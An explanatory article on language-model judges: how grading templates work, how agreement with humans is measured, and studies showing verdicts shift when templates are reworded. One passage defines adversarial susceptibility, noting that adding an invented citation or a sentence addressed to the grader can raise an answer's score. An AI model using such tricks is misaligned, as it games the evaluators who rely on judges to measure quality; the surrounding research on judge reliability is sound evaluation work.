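# Template sensitivity and adversarial susceptibility of language-model judges

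## How a language model is made into a judge

A language-model judge is a large language model instructed to grade a text or choose between texts, usually written by another language model. Chatbot developers need to know whether a new version answers better than the old one, but an open-ended request, such as one for a travel post or an explanation of inflation for a child, has no single correct answer that a program could check. People can rate the answers, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference text, which is cheap and repeatable but misses most of what makes an answer good. A language model can follow a written grading guide quickly and cheaply, and *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of language-model judges to that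 combination.

A language-model judge's verdict can change when someone rewords the grading instructions, and a writer can shape an answer to get a higher grade than it deserves.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice and published the first systematic study of it in June 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Other groups were trying the same idea at the time. Zheng and colleagues built two benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure how well it worked. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, graded the MT-Bench answers. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed GPT-4's grades beside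 a ranking based on 42,000 human votes.

Leaderboards remain a main use of judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one that grew out of the Arena, in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 500 hard prompts with fixed baseline answers. Judges also filter machine-written training data and supply rewards during training, according to You and colleagues. Safety testers use judges too. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), judges rate chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Because the method doesn't require the text to be machine-written, judges can also mark student essays, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) mentions academic peer review as a possible use.

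### From template to verdict

Some teams train a model specially for grading, but a general-purpose model will do. A judge template turns the model into a judge. It consists of the fixed instructions, criteria and layout into which a program inserts the question and the answer. In the short invented example below, the right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is a complete template.

| Part | Wording |
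|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced examiner. |
| Instruction | Grade the answer below to a reader's question. |
| Criteria | Consider whether the answer is accurate, complete and clear. |
| Score scale | Use a whole number from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). |
| Request for reasons | First explain your grade in two or three sentences. |
| Output format | Then write the grade on its own line, in the form "Score: 3". |
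| Slots | Question: {question} Answer: {answer} |

The program replaces the words in curly brackets with a real question and a real answer and sends the completed text, called the prompt, to the model. The model generates a reply, and a few lines of code search it for "Score:" and store the number that follows as the verdict.

You et al. write judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is everything supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict the judge J returns. Gu et al. use a similar formula with an explicit symbol for joining x to C. Because x and C are joined, the model receives the instructions and the answer as one run of text, and only labels and layout show where the template stops and the answer begins.

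Templates vary in every part. Zheng and colleagues' template for grading single answers tells the model to act as an impartial judge, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and sets a scale of 1 to 10. Gu and colleagues found scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and 0 to 100 elsewhere. Some templates don't ask for reasons. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, compares a short prompt that asks only for the preferred answer with a longer one that has the judge write its own answer to the question, analyse both candidates and then decide. The order of the reasons and the score matters because a language model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Reasons can therefore influence the score only if they come before it.

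Extracting the verdict can be difficult because a judge may phrase it in different ways. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a judge writes "Response 1 is better" one time and "The better one is response 1" another. A search rule written for one phrasing misses the other, and the program records an error or a wrong verdict. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 broke the required format in 2.5% of cases, while GPT-4 never did. Developers can prescribe the exact closing line, as the invented template does, or restrict the model's output to a fixed format as it writes. A third method ignores the written reply and uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as a score between 0 and 1.

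### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based judging

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one answer and gives it a score or a label. The template above is pointwise. Given the question "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" and an answer about chlorophyll breaking down, the judge might return a 4.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the template allows it. If the chlorophyll answer is A and an answer giving frost as the cause is B, the judge should return A. Judges may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

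In reference-based grading, the judge decides whether an answer matches a supplied correct answer. If the question is when the Berlin Wall fell and the reference is "1989", the judge should accept "in November of 1989, after weeks of protest" and reject "1991". *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, uses this method. Its judge returns yes or no, and it was right 92.67% of the time on 300 answers that people had also labelled.

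The choice between these forms depends partly on how many judge calls each needs. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, and among a hundred models it takes 4,950, whereas pointwise scoring needs one call per answer. Pointwise scores are coarser, however, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more when the judge model changes. The forms can also give different results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still prefer the lower-scored answer when it sees them side by side. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's pointwise scores and pairwise choices agreed on the winner 97% of the time when neither gave a tie, but matched only 70% of the time when ties were included.

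A reference answer helps most where the judge might get the question wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Instructing it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, though its own working often repeated the mistakes in the answers it was grading. When GPT-4 solved each problem separately and its solution was then included in the template as a reference, the failures fell to 3. Twenty trials are few, and GPT-4 is an old model, but the experiment shows that a judge can misgrade a question it is able to answer.

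### Testing the judge

A meta-evaluation is a study that tests the judge itself, usually by measuring how often it agrees with people. Researchers have people label a sample of answers, run the judge on the same sample and count the matches. Some meta-evaluations instead check the judge's verdicts on answers known to be right or wrong, and some compare its verdicts with its own earlier ones.

Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers. GPT-4 agreed with the labellers on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner, and the labellers agreed with one another on 81%. These figures did much to establish the practice of using language models as judges, but they exclude ties. When ties are counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63% respectively, compared with 33% for random choice.

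Whether 85% agreement with people is good depends on how often people agree with each other. It looks good here because the labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time, but it would look poor if they nearly always agreed. A judge can match people more closely than they match each other, as GPT-4 did here, if it tends to side with the majority. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) makes the same comparison on a small scale. Six annotators, two to each item, labelled whether each of 90 chatbot replies contained a specified violation. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time.

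Researchers report two error rates because a single percentage does not show which way the judge errs. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the judge wrongly marks positive, and the false negative rate is the share of positive cases that it wrongly marks negative. When the judge grades answers as correct or incorrect, "positive" normally means correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that passes. In a safety test, "positive" may mean a harmful reply, so a false negative is a harmful reply that the judge missed. Because the meaning varies, each study has to define "positive".

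The two rates can distort a model's score in opposite directions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly. The judge passes 90% of the correct half and 30% of the incorrect half, so the model's reported accuracy is 45% plus 15%, or 60%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a real gap of 40 points between the two models shrinks to 24. The errors cancel only at a true accuracy of 75%, and the reported score is too high below that point and too low above it.

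Researchers who know the judge's error rates can correct the reported score. Here, subtracting 0.30 from the score and dividing the result by 0.60 turns 60% back into 50%. In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labelled, so the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected score.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is also flawed because two raters can agree often without telling cases apart at all. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of an observer who says "no" to everything. This observer will agree 80% of the time with a colleague who says "no" 80% of the time.

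Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An observer who always says "no" gets a kappa of 0.

Suppose a person and a judge each label 90% of answers "good" and 10% "bad". If their labels were unrelated, both would say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, they have gained 8 of the 18 points possible above chance, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. In a sample of 100 answers, this could mean that both say "good" to 85, both say "bad" to 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with the judge catching only five of the ten answers that the person calls bad.

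The same raw agreement can go with a much higher kappa. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 as judge matched the human consensus on 90.8% of 997 replies, with a kappa of 0.857. By the kappa formula, chance agreement was about 36%, which suggests that the verdicts were spread over more than two labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct choice. GPT-4o (May 2024) agreed with the correct labels on 66.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.875.

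A common rule of thumb calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values above 0.80 very good. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78, with a range of 0.59 to 0.88, in ten studies that compared judges with human experts. Kappas from different datasets need to be compared with care because kappa shrinks when one category is rare, even if the raters are just as accurate, as the University of York guide shows. An overall kappa can also hide very uneven performance. In the psychosis study, a majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria.

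### Changing the template and changing the answer

Agreement figures describe a judge under particular conditions. Norman and colleagues, for instance, ran all 21 judges with a single pairwise template, and benchmark answers normally come from models that were answering the question, not trying to influence a judge. In the notation ŷ = J(x, C), such a meta-evaluation doesn't measure how ŷ changes when C changes or when someone chooses x to influence the judge.

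Template sensitivity is a change in the verdict on the same answer when the template changes but the requested judgement does not. If the invented template listed its criteria as "clear, complete and accurate" instead of "accurate, complete and clear", and the chlorophyll answer's score dropped from 4 to 3, the drop would reflect the template's wording rather than the answer's quality. Researchers can detect this without human labels, because two different verdicts on the same answer cannot both be right.

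A judge is adversarially susceptible if, with the template fixed, someone can change an answer to get a better verdict without making the answer better. For example, adding an invented citation or a sentence addressed to the grader might raise the frost answer's score from 2 to 4. A higher score alone doesn't prove the judge is at fault, because the revision may have improved the answer. The experimenter therefore has to know what the answer deserves, either from human labels or by making the answer so empty that no reasonable grader could pass it.

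## Measuring whether rewording the instructions changes the verdict

To show that a judge is template-sensitive, a researcher has to establish that the two templates call for the same judgement and that the verdicts differ by more than chance would produce. The second condition is needed because some judges give different verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice.

Whether two templates call for the same judgement is partly a matter of opinion. Hardly anyone would see a difference between "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", but a template that adds politeness to the criteria clearly calls for a different judgement. Many edits fall in between. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) limits its test to three small edits: typos, extra line breaks, and synonyms for verbs and adjectives. It treats rewriting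 whole sentences or reordering the items of a scoring guide as creating a new measuring instrument, which needs its own test. This cautious rule makes it easy to defend the claim that the judgement stayed the same. But two teams that want to measure the same quality usually write their templates separately, and those templates differ by far more than a few synonyms.

For each token of its reply, a judge model computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the program running the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. A judge running at temperature 1 can therefore give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next, with no change in the prompt. Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same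 verdict when it receives the identical prompt twice.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used Qwen3.5-397B as a judge to label 300 conversations with verdicts such as "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". The researchers then changed the required output format, told the judge to give its reasons before its verdict, and ran it again. Of the 299 conversations with a valid verdict in both runs, 275 (92.0%) kept the same one. The 24 changes went in several directions, so the researchers attributed them to noise on ambiguous conversations. They may be right, but they ran each template only once, so they couldn't measure how often the judge repeats its verdict on identical prompts. That rate could be 92%, in which case the new template had no effect, or 100%, in which case it caused all 24 changes.

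### Sending the identical prompt again

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, studied the effect of repeating a prompt without rewording it. They took 55 questions from three benchmarks, generated five answers to each, and had three judges pick the best answer. Each judge received each prompt 100 times, with only a change of random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. The judges were small open models of that time: Starling-LM-7B-beta, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 1.1 7B.

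To summarise the repeats, the researchers used McDonald's omega, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test all measure the same thing. Here each repeat takes the place of a test question:

omega = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ]

In this formula, λᵢ measures how closely repeat i follows the judgement common to all the repeats, θᵢᵢ is the random error in repeat i, and θᵢⱼ is the error that repeats i and j share, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty assume to be zero. Omega is 1 if all the variation in the verdicts reflects the common judgement, and it falls towards 0 as noise accounts for more of the variation. As a rule of thumb, values above 0.7 are considered acceptable.

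At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and 24 of the 36 values fell below 0.7. Lowering the temperature within this range did not reliably raise omega. On a set of hard reasoning questions, Gemma's omega rose from 0.72 at temperature 1 to 0.80 at temperature 0.25, while Llama's fell from 0.71 to 0.66. The exact values need some caution because psychologists designed omega for numerical scores, and the five answers were labeled with the letters A to E, which have no natural order here.

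At temperature 0, every judge gave the same verdict all 100 times, so omega was exactly 1. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" and warn against interpreting it as reliability. At that temperature, a judge that favours answer A by 51 to 49 returns A every time, as does one that favours it by 99 to 1. Perfect repetition can therefore hide a near tie, which a slight rewording may be enough to reverse.

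Omega also depended heavily on the task. It was about 0.99 when the same three judges only had to mark answers right or wrong against a supplied correct answer.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each pairwise comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025). Each of the 29 questions came with two good answers, so that the comparisons would be close. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 10 questions, but on 8 others more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so position bias may account for part of the disagreement.

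Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average share of inconsistent verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining variation comes from the provider's computers, where rounding and the grouping of requests can vary slightly between calls. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, who ran their judges on their own hardware, saw no variation at temperature 0. Users of hosted models therefore cannot assume that temperature 0 will give the same verdict every time.

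Yagubyan also tested a second template on ten of the questions, with 20 repeats per template and judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Chance alone would probably produce only one or two changes in 20 cases, because in Yagubyan's simulation a majority of 20 repeats matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. But the second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it did more than reword the first. The sample is also so small that, even if the 20 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of change would run from about 11% to 47%.

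### Subtracting the judge's own noise

To isolate the effect of wording, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often a judge's verdicts match across two wordings and subtracts how often they match when the same wording is repeated.

Suppose a judge has to choose between answers A and B. It chooses A with probability 0.7 under the first wording and 0.5 under the second.

| Prompts sent | Probability that the two verdicts match |
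|---|---|
| First wording twice | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 |
| Second wording twice | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

Average agreement is 0.54 when the same wording is repeated and 0.50 across the wordings, so the result is 0.50 − 0.54 = −0.04. Without any rewording, 46% of the verdicts would differ, and the new wording adds only four percentage points. Most of the 50% disagreement implied by the last row therefore can't be attributed to rewording.

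The general formula follows from the same steps. If the judge returns verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, then

Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

Apart from sampling error, the result is zero if the wording leaves all the probabilities unchanged and negative if it changes any of them.

The subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable. If rewording lowers the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.4, the formula gives −0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the program always takes the more probable verdict, so the judge returns A every time under the first wording and B every time under the second, and the result is −1. The rewording had the same effect on the model in both cases, but random draws hid most of it at temperature 1. A judge that picks at random under both wordings gets a result of 0, the same as a perfectly stable judge.

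Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore publish a judge's repeat agreement beside each result and draw no conclusion from results where that agreement is below 0.90. They adopted this rule after a discarded pilot in which a wrong setting made the judge so noisy that the effect of wording disappeared, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake.

### Four tasks and 25 judges

The benchmark contains 880 items from collections that people had already labelled. Each item comes with two of the five templates for its task, and every judge receives each template twice, for four calls per item. In the two pairwise tasks, each pair of texts also appears in both orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 of the 25 judges at temperature 0; the other, Claude Opus 4.7, does not accept a temperature setting.

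Even at temperature 0, some judges did not always repeat their verdicts. Repeat agreement ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across the 98 judge-task combinations that produced a result. It was below 0.90 for eleven combinations, six of them on the coherence task. The table below gives the average loss of agreement over the other 87 combinations, where a loss of 0.181 means agreement across wordings was 18.1 percentage points lower than repeat agreement.

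| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Judges included | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct, yes or no | 250 | 24 | 0.057 |
| Preference | Which of two chatbot answers is better | 130 | 20 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages suits a query about COVID-19 better | 250 | 24 | 0.034 |

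All four losses differ from zero by more than sampling error. That is weak evidence, because the formula gives a negative number whenever two wordings shift the probabilities at all, and even a trivial shift is detectable in a large enough sample. So Bellibatlu and colleagues also test whether each loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss they consider important in practice. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results, which makes it less strict than one fixed in advance.

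The result of this test depends on whether the analysis treats the judges as independent. Models from the same company share training data and methods, so three Qwen models with similar losses are not three independent pieces of evidence. If all the judges are treated as independent anyway, all four tasks pass the 0.02 threshold. If they are grouped by the eight companies that trained them, the margins of error grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and only coherence and factuality pass. Preference narrowly misses and relevance misses clearly. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

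On each of the preference and relevance tasks, 13 of the individual judges had too few items for the test to detect a loss as small as the one measured for them, so not detecting a loss does not show that judges are stable on these tasks.

Individual judges also differed widely from the averages. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062. But Gemini's repeat agreement was only 0.902, just above the cut-off, compared with 1.000 for Llama, so some of Gemini's sensitivity may be obscured by noise.

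### Rating scales, model size and agent programs

Coherence has five possible verdicts while the other tasks have two, so there are more boundaries across which a rewording can push a verdict. To measure the effect of the wider scale, Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and ratings of 1 to 3 as "low", then recalculated the loss. It fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the width of the scale accounts for about three fifths of the original loss. The remaining loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. A different dividing line would have given a different figure.

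Most of the changes on the five-point scale were small. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, gave 84.8% of the summaries the same rating under both wordings. Its agreement between wordings was 0.941 on a version of kappa that includes partial credit for close ratings, so its ratings seldom changed by much. A shift from 4 to 3 matters little if a team averages thousands of scores, but it can determine whether a single answer passes a cut-off.

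A two-way scale can also hide changes that a scale with more points would show. If a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60, a judge at temperature 0 still answers "yes". The small loss on relevance may mean that judges are stable when they compare passages, or that a choice between two letters is too coarse to show the instability. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer yes-or-no templates for their stability alone.

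Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to rewording when Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three Qwen 3 models of the same generation, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The losses were 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality, and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 on relevance, so the 14-billion model was the most stable on both. The coherence results can't be used for this comparison because the two smaller models had repeat agreement below 0.90 on that task. Three models from one family are too few to generalize from, but these results don't support choosing a larger judge for its stability.

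The software around a judge also affects the measurement. Most of the results come from direct requests to the model, but for one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, Bellibatlu and colleagues also sent the items through an agent harness, a program that lets a model carry out longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty, and the researchers could not set the temperature when using it.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 on coherence | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Loss |
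|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Agent harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.124 |

The judge was much less consistent in the harness, but its measured loss was smaller. The loss is repeat agreement minus agreement across wordings, and repeat agreement fell further. The loss also shrank on the other three tasks. Batching and temperature control both changed, so the comparison does not identify the cause. It does suggest that teams should measure a judge in the software they will use it in, and check repeat agreement before concluding that a loss is small.

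### How a test of rewording can go wrong

The study includes no OpenAI models as judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues had planned to reach the GPT models through a subscription tool but left them out because the tool does not show its settings. They also dropped three flagship models because of cost, and most of the remaining judges are small or medium-sized. All the templates are in English and are one or two short sentences long. Many templates used in practice are longer, with lists of criteria and explanations of each score, and judges may be more or less sensitive to rewording in them.

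A more basic limit is that no person or model rated whether the two templates in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same judgement. A program checked that both templates allow the same verdicts, that "yes" means the same thing in both, and that they use vocabulary suited to the task. But if the two templates ask slightly different questions, a judge that answers both correctly will look unstable. A reader can inspect the short templates and will probably find most pairs equivalent, but that remains an assumption.

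A faulty template can make a judge look inconsistent when it is not. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of the benchmark after reviewers criticised it. One of its factuality templates asked whether a text contained errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate. For a correct text, the right answer was "no" to the first question and "yes" to the others, so a judge that understood both questions was marked inconsistent. The inverted template produced almost the same rate of disagreement in every judge. Real sensitivity would vary from model to model, so the uniform rate pointed to a fault in the test.

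In the pairwise tasks of that version, the correct answer always came first. A judge that answered "A" every time would have looked perfectly accurate and stable without comparing anything. The paper also described the items as coming from established benchmarks, but someone had written 75 items directly into the program.

The rebuilt benchmark also had hidden faults at first. The program rotated through pairs of templates in a fixed order while alternating between correct and incorrect statements. The two cycles ran in step, so the choice of templates revealed the right answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found such faults by calculating what rules that ignore meaning would score. In the released version, always choosing A is right 50% of the time in both pairwise tasks, and choosing the longer text is right 48% of the time on relevance and 51% on preference.

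Testing too few judges can also be misleading. In an earlier version of their study, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested three judges from a single company and concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. They withdrew that claim after testing 25 judges and finding that the two effects were similar in size.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported change in language models' test scores when questions are reworded comes from rigid scoring methods. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a program that counts matching words gives it only half credit. Rewording a question can change the form of the answer, and therefore the score, even when the answer is right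 each time.

Hua and colleagues put questions from six benchmarks to seven models, using 12 templates for each benchmark. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods where these existed, and also with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the usual method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options and ignores the text it writes. With this method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

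The ranking of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings from different templates matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. A judge was not always necessary, since on a mathematics benchmark a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions matched the judge's figure of 0.96.

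A lenient judge could produce this stability by accepting almost anything, so Hua and colleagues checked its verdicts against human labels. Three students marked 3,600 answers, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.92. The labels support the main claim but also show some remaining sensitivity. Only 73% of the questions kept the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, and the figure fell to 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A model's average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

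The objection concerns models that answer questions. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions given to those models, but did not reword the judge's template to see whether its verdicts changed. They obtained nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, but used the same template. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the objection therefore shifts the question to the judge. If a judge replaces rigid scoring because it handles different wordings of an answer, researchers still need to know how well it handles different wordings of its own instructions.

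The reply is sound, but rigid scoring is still a problem because a program also has to read the judge's verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept only a fixed set of labels and count an unreadable reply as a disagreement. One of their results shows that this can inflate the losses, though they argue that it cannot because their tasks have so few possible labels. On the relevance task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable under one template of each pair and 12% under the other. Some of the relevance templates contain the phrase "A or B only", while others leave out "only", which gives the judge more room to add an explanation. Much of the apparent change in this judge's verdicts was therefore a change in format. The rule on repeat agreement excluded this result from the averages, but smaller differences in format could remain in the other results.

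Different tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Hua and colleagues had the judge grade answers against a reference. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found almost perfect repetition on this kind of task, even with small models from 2024. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave their judges no reference answers and found by far the largest loss where the judge had to rate a quality on a five-point scale.

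## The parts of a scoring prompt that shift the score

A template for a five-point scale usually describes the kind of answer that earns each score, and some templates add a reference answer. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied these parts one at a time and counted how many scores changed. They had noticed the problem while grading a financial-advice assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer to the template shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

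### Score order and score labels

The baseline template listed the score descriptions from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. In four other versions, Li and colleagues reversed the list, shuffled it, replaced the numbers with the letters E to A, or replaced them with the Roman numerals i to v. In a fifth, they added a reference answer labelled as worth 5 points. Five judges from 2024 and 2025 scored 5,421 answers from four datasets, but only two of the datasets, with 4,781 of the answers, had reference answers.

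Two measures compare each new score s′ᵢ with the baseline score sᵢ for the same answer, over n answers:

flip rate = (number of answers with s′ᵢ ≠ sᵢ) / n

mean absolute deviation = Σ|s′ᵢ − sᵢ| / n

Suppose four answers score 3, 4, 4 and 5 under the baseline and 3, 3, 4 and 3 under the new template. Two of the four scores changed, so the flip rate is 50%. The changes add up to 3 points, so the mean absolute deviation is 0.75. Dividing the mean absolute deviation by the flip rate gives the average size of a change, here 1.5 points.

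The table gives the flip rates on BiGGen Bench, the largest of the datasets, with 2,780 answers.

| Change to the template | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| Scores in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Letters as labels | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
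| Roman numerals as labels | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Full-mark reference answer added | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 35.4% |

Across all four datasets, reordering or relabelling the scores changed 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Most of these changes were small. When the prompt listed the scores from 5 to 1, for example, the average change on BiGGen Bench was 1.2 points.

GPT-4o's results fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger and more capable judges are more stable, but other comparisons don't. DeepSeek-V3 has about twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet random order changed more of its scores on three of the four datasets. On MT-Bench, Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores and 40% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's.

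Some of the changes may be noise. The researchers set the temperature to 0 but report no second run of the baseline template, so their results don't show how much a judge's scores vary when the template stays the same. For GPT-4o, this variation is probably small. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, sent it identical pairwise prompts five times at temperature 0 and found it about 97% consistent. But scores on a five-point scale have more room to vary than a choice between two answers, and there is no comparable figure for the other four judges.

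Nearly a quarter of the scores could change without making GPT-4o a noticeably better or worse judge overall. BiGGen Bench includes human scores, so Li and colleagues could measure how closely each template's ranking of the answers matched the human ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.567 with the baseline template, 0.584 with the list reversed, 0.595 with random order, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. These similar correlations would make sense if most of the changes affected answers on the border between two scores, where either score is defensible.

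Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional templates, such as a reversed list or letter grades, because these sometimes raised the correlation. The evidence for this is thin, since most of the gains are small and reported without margins of error, and a change that helped one judge often hurt another. They also advise against random order, saying it tends to make every judge less accurate, but it raised GPT-4o's correlation on three of the four datasets.

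GPT-4.1 produced the "golden" scores used as ground truth for MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench. Where human scores were available, GPT-4.1's correlation with them was only 0.60 to 0.64. A template that raises a judge's correlation with the golden scores on these two datasets brings the judge's scores closer to GPT-4.1's, which may not make them more accurate.

### Adding a reference answer

Adding a full-mark reference answer changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores, far more than any reordering or relabelling did. Li and colleagues count this as bias too, but a changed score may well be more accurate, because a reference answer gives the judge new information. It may reveal a mistake the judge had missed or a point that a complete answer should include.

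Their data suggest that many of the changes were corrections. In a separate run with a full-mark reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.605 on BiGGen Bench and 0.634 on FLASK, the other dataset with human scores. Without a reference, it was 0.567 and 0.553. The run with the reference also took the majority of three scores, which may have contributed to the gain. But the researchers found the same advantage when they compared references of different quality, and they recommend using a full-mark reference answer wherever one exists.

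Lower-scoring references had a more worrying effect. Li and colleagues obtained them by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o take turns writing answers worth 1 to 4 points and checking each other's work. When the template included one of these, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the answer under evaluation a score close to the reference's. A 2-point reference should help a judge recognise other 2-point answers without moving the scores of better or worse answers closer to 2.

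### Choosing a score as a multiple-choice question

A judge that picks a score from a list of descriptions is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favour an option because of its place in the list. This bias is hard to detect in normal use, because a judge that gives many 4s may be favouring the fourth position, or the answers may deserve a 4.

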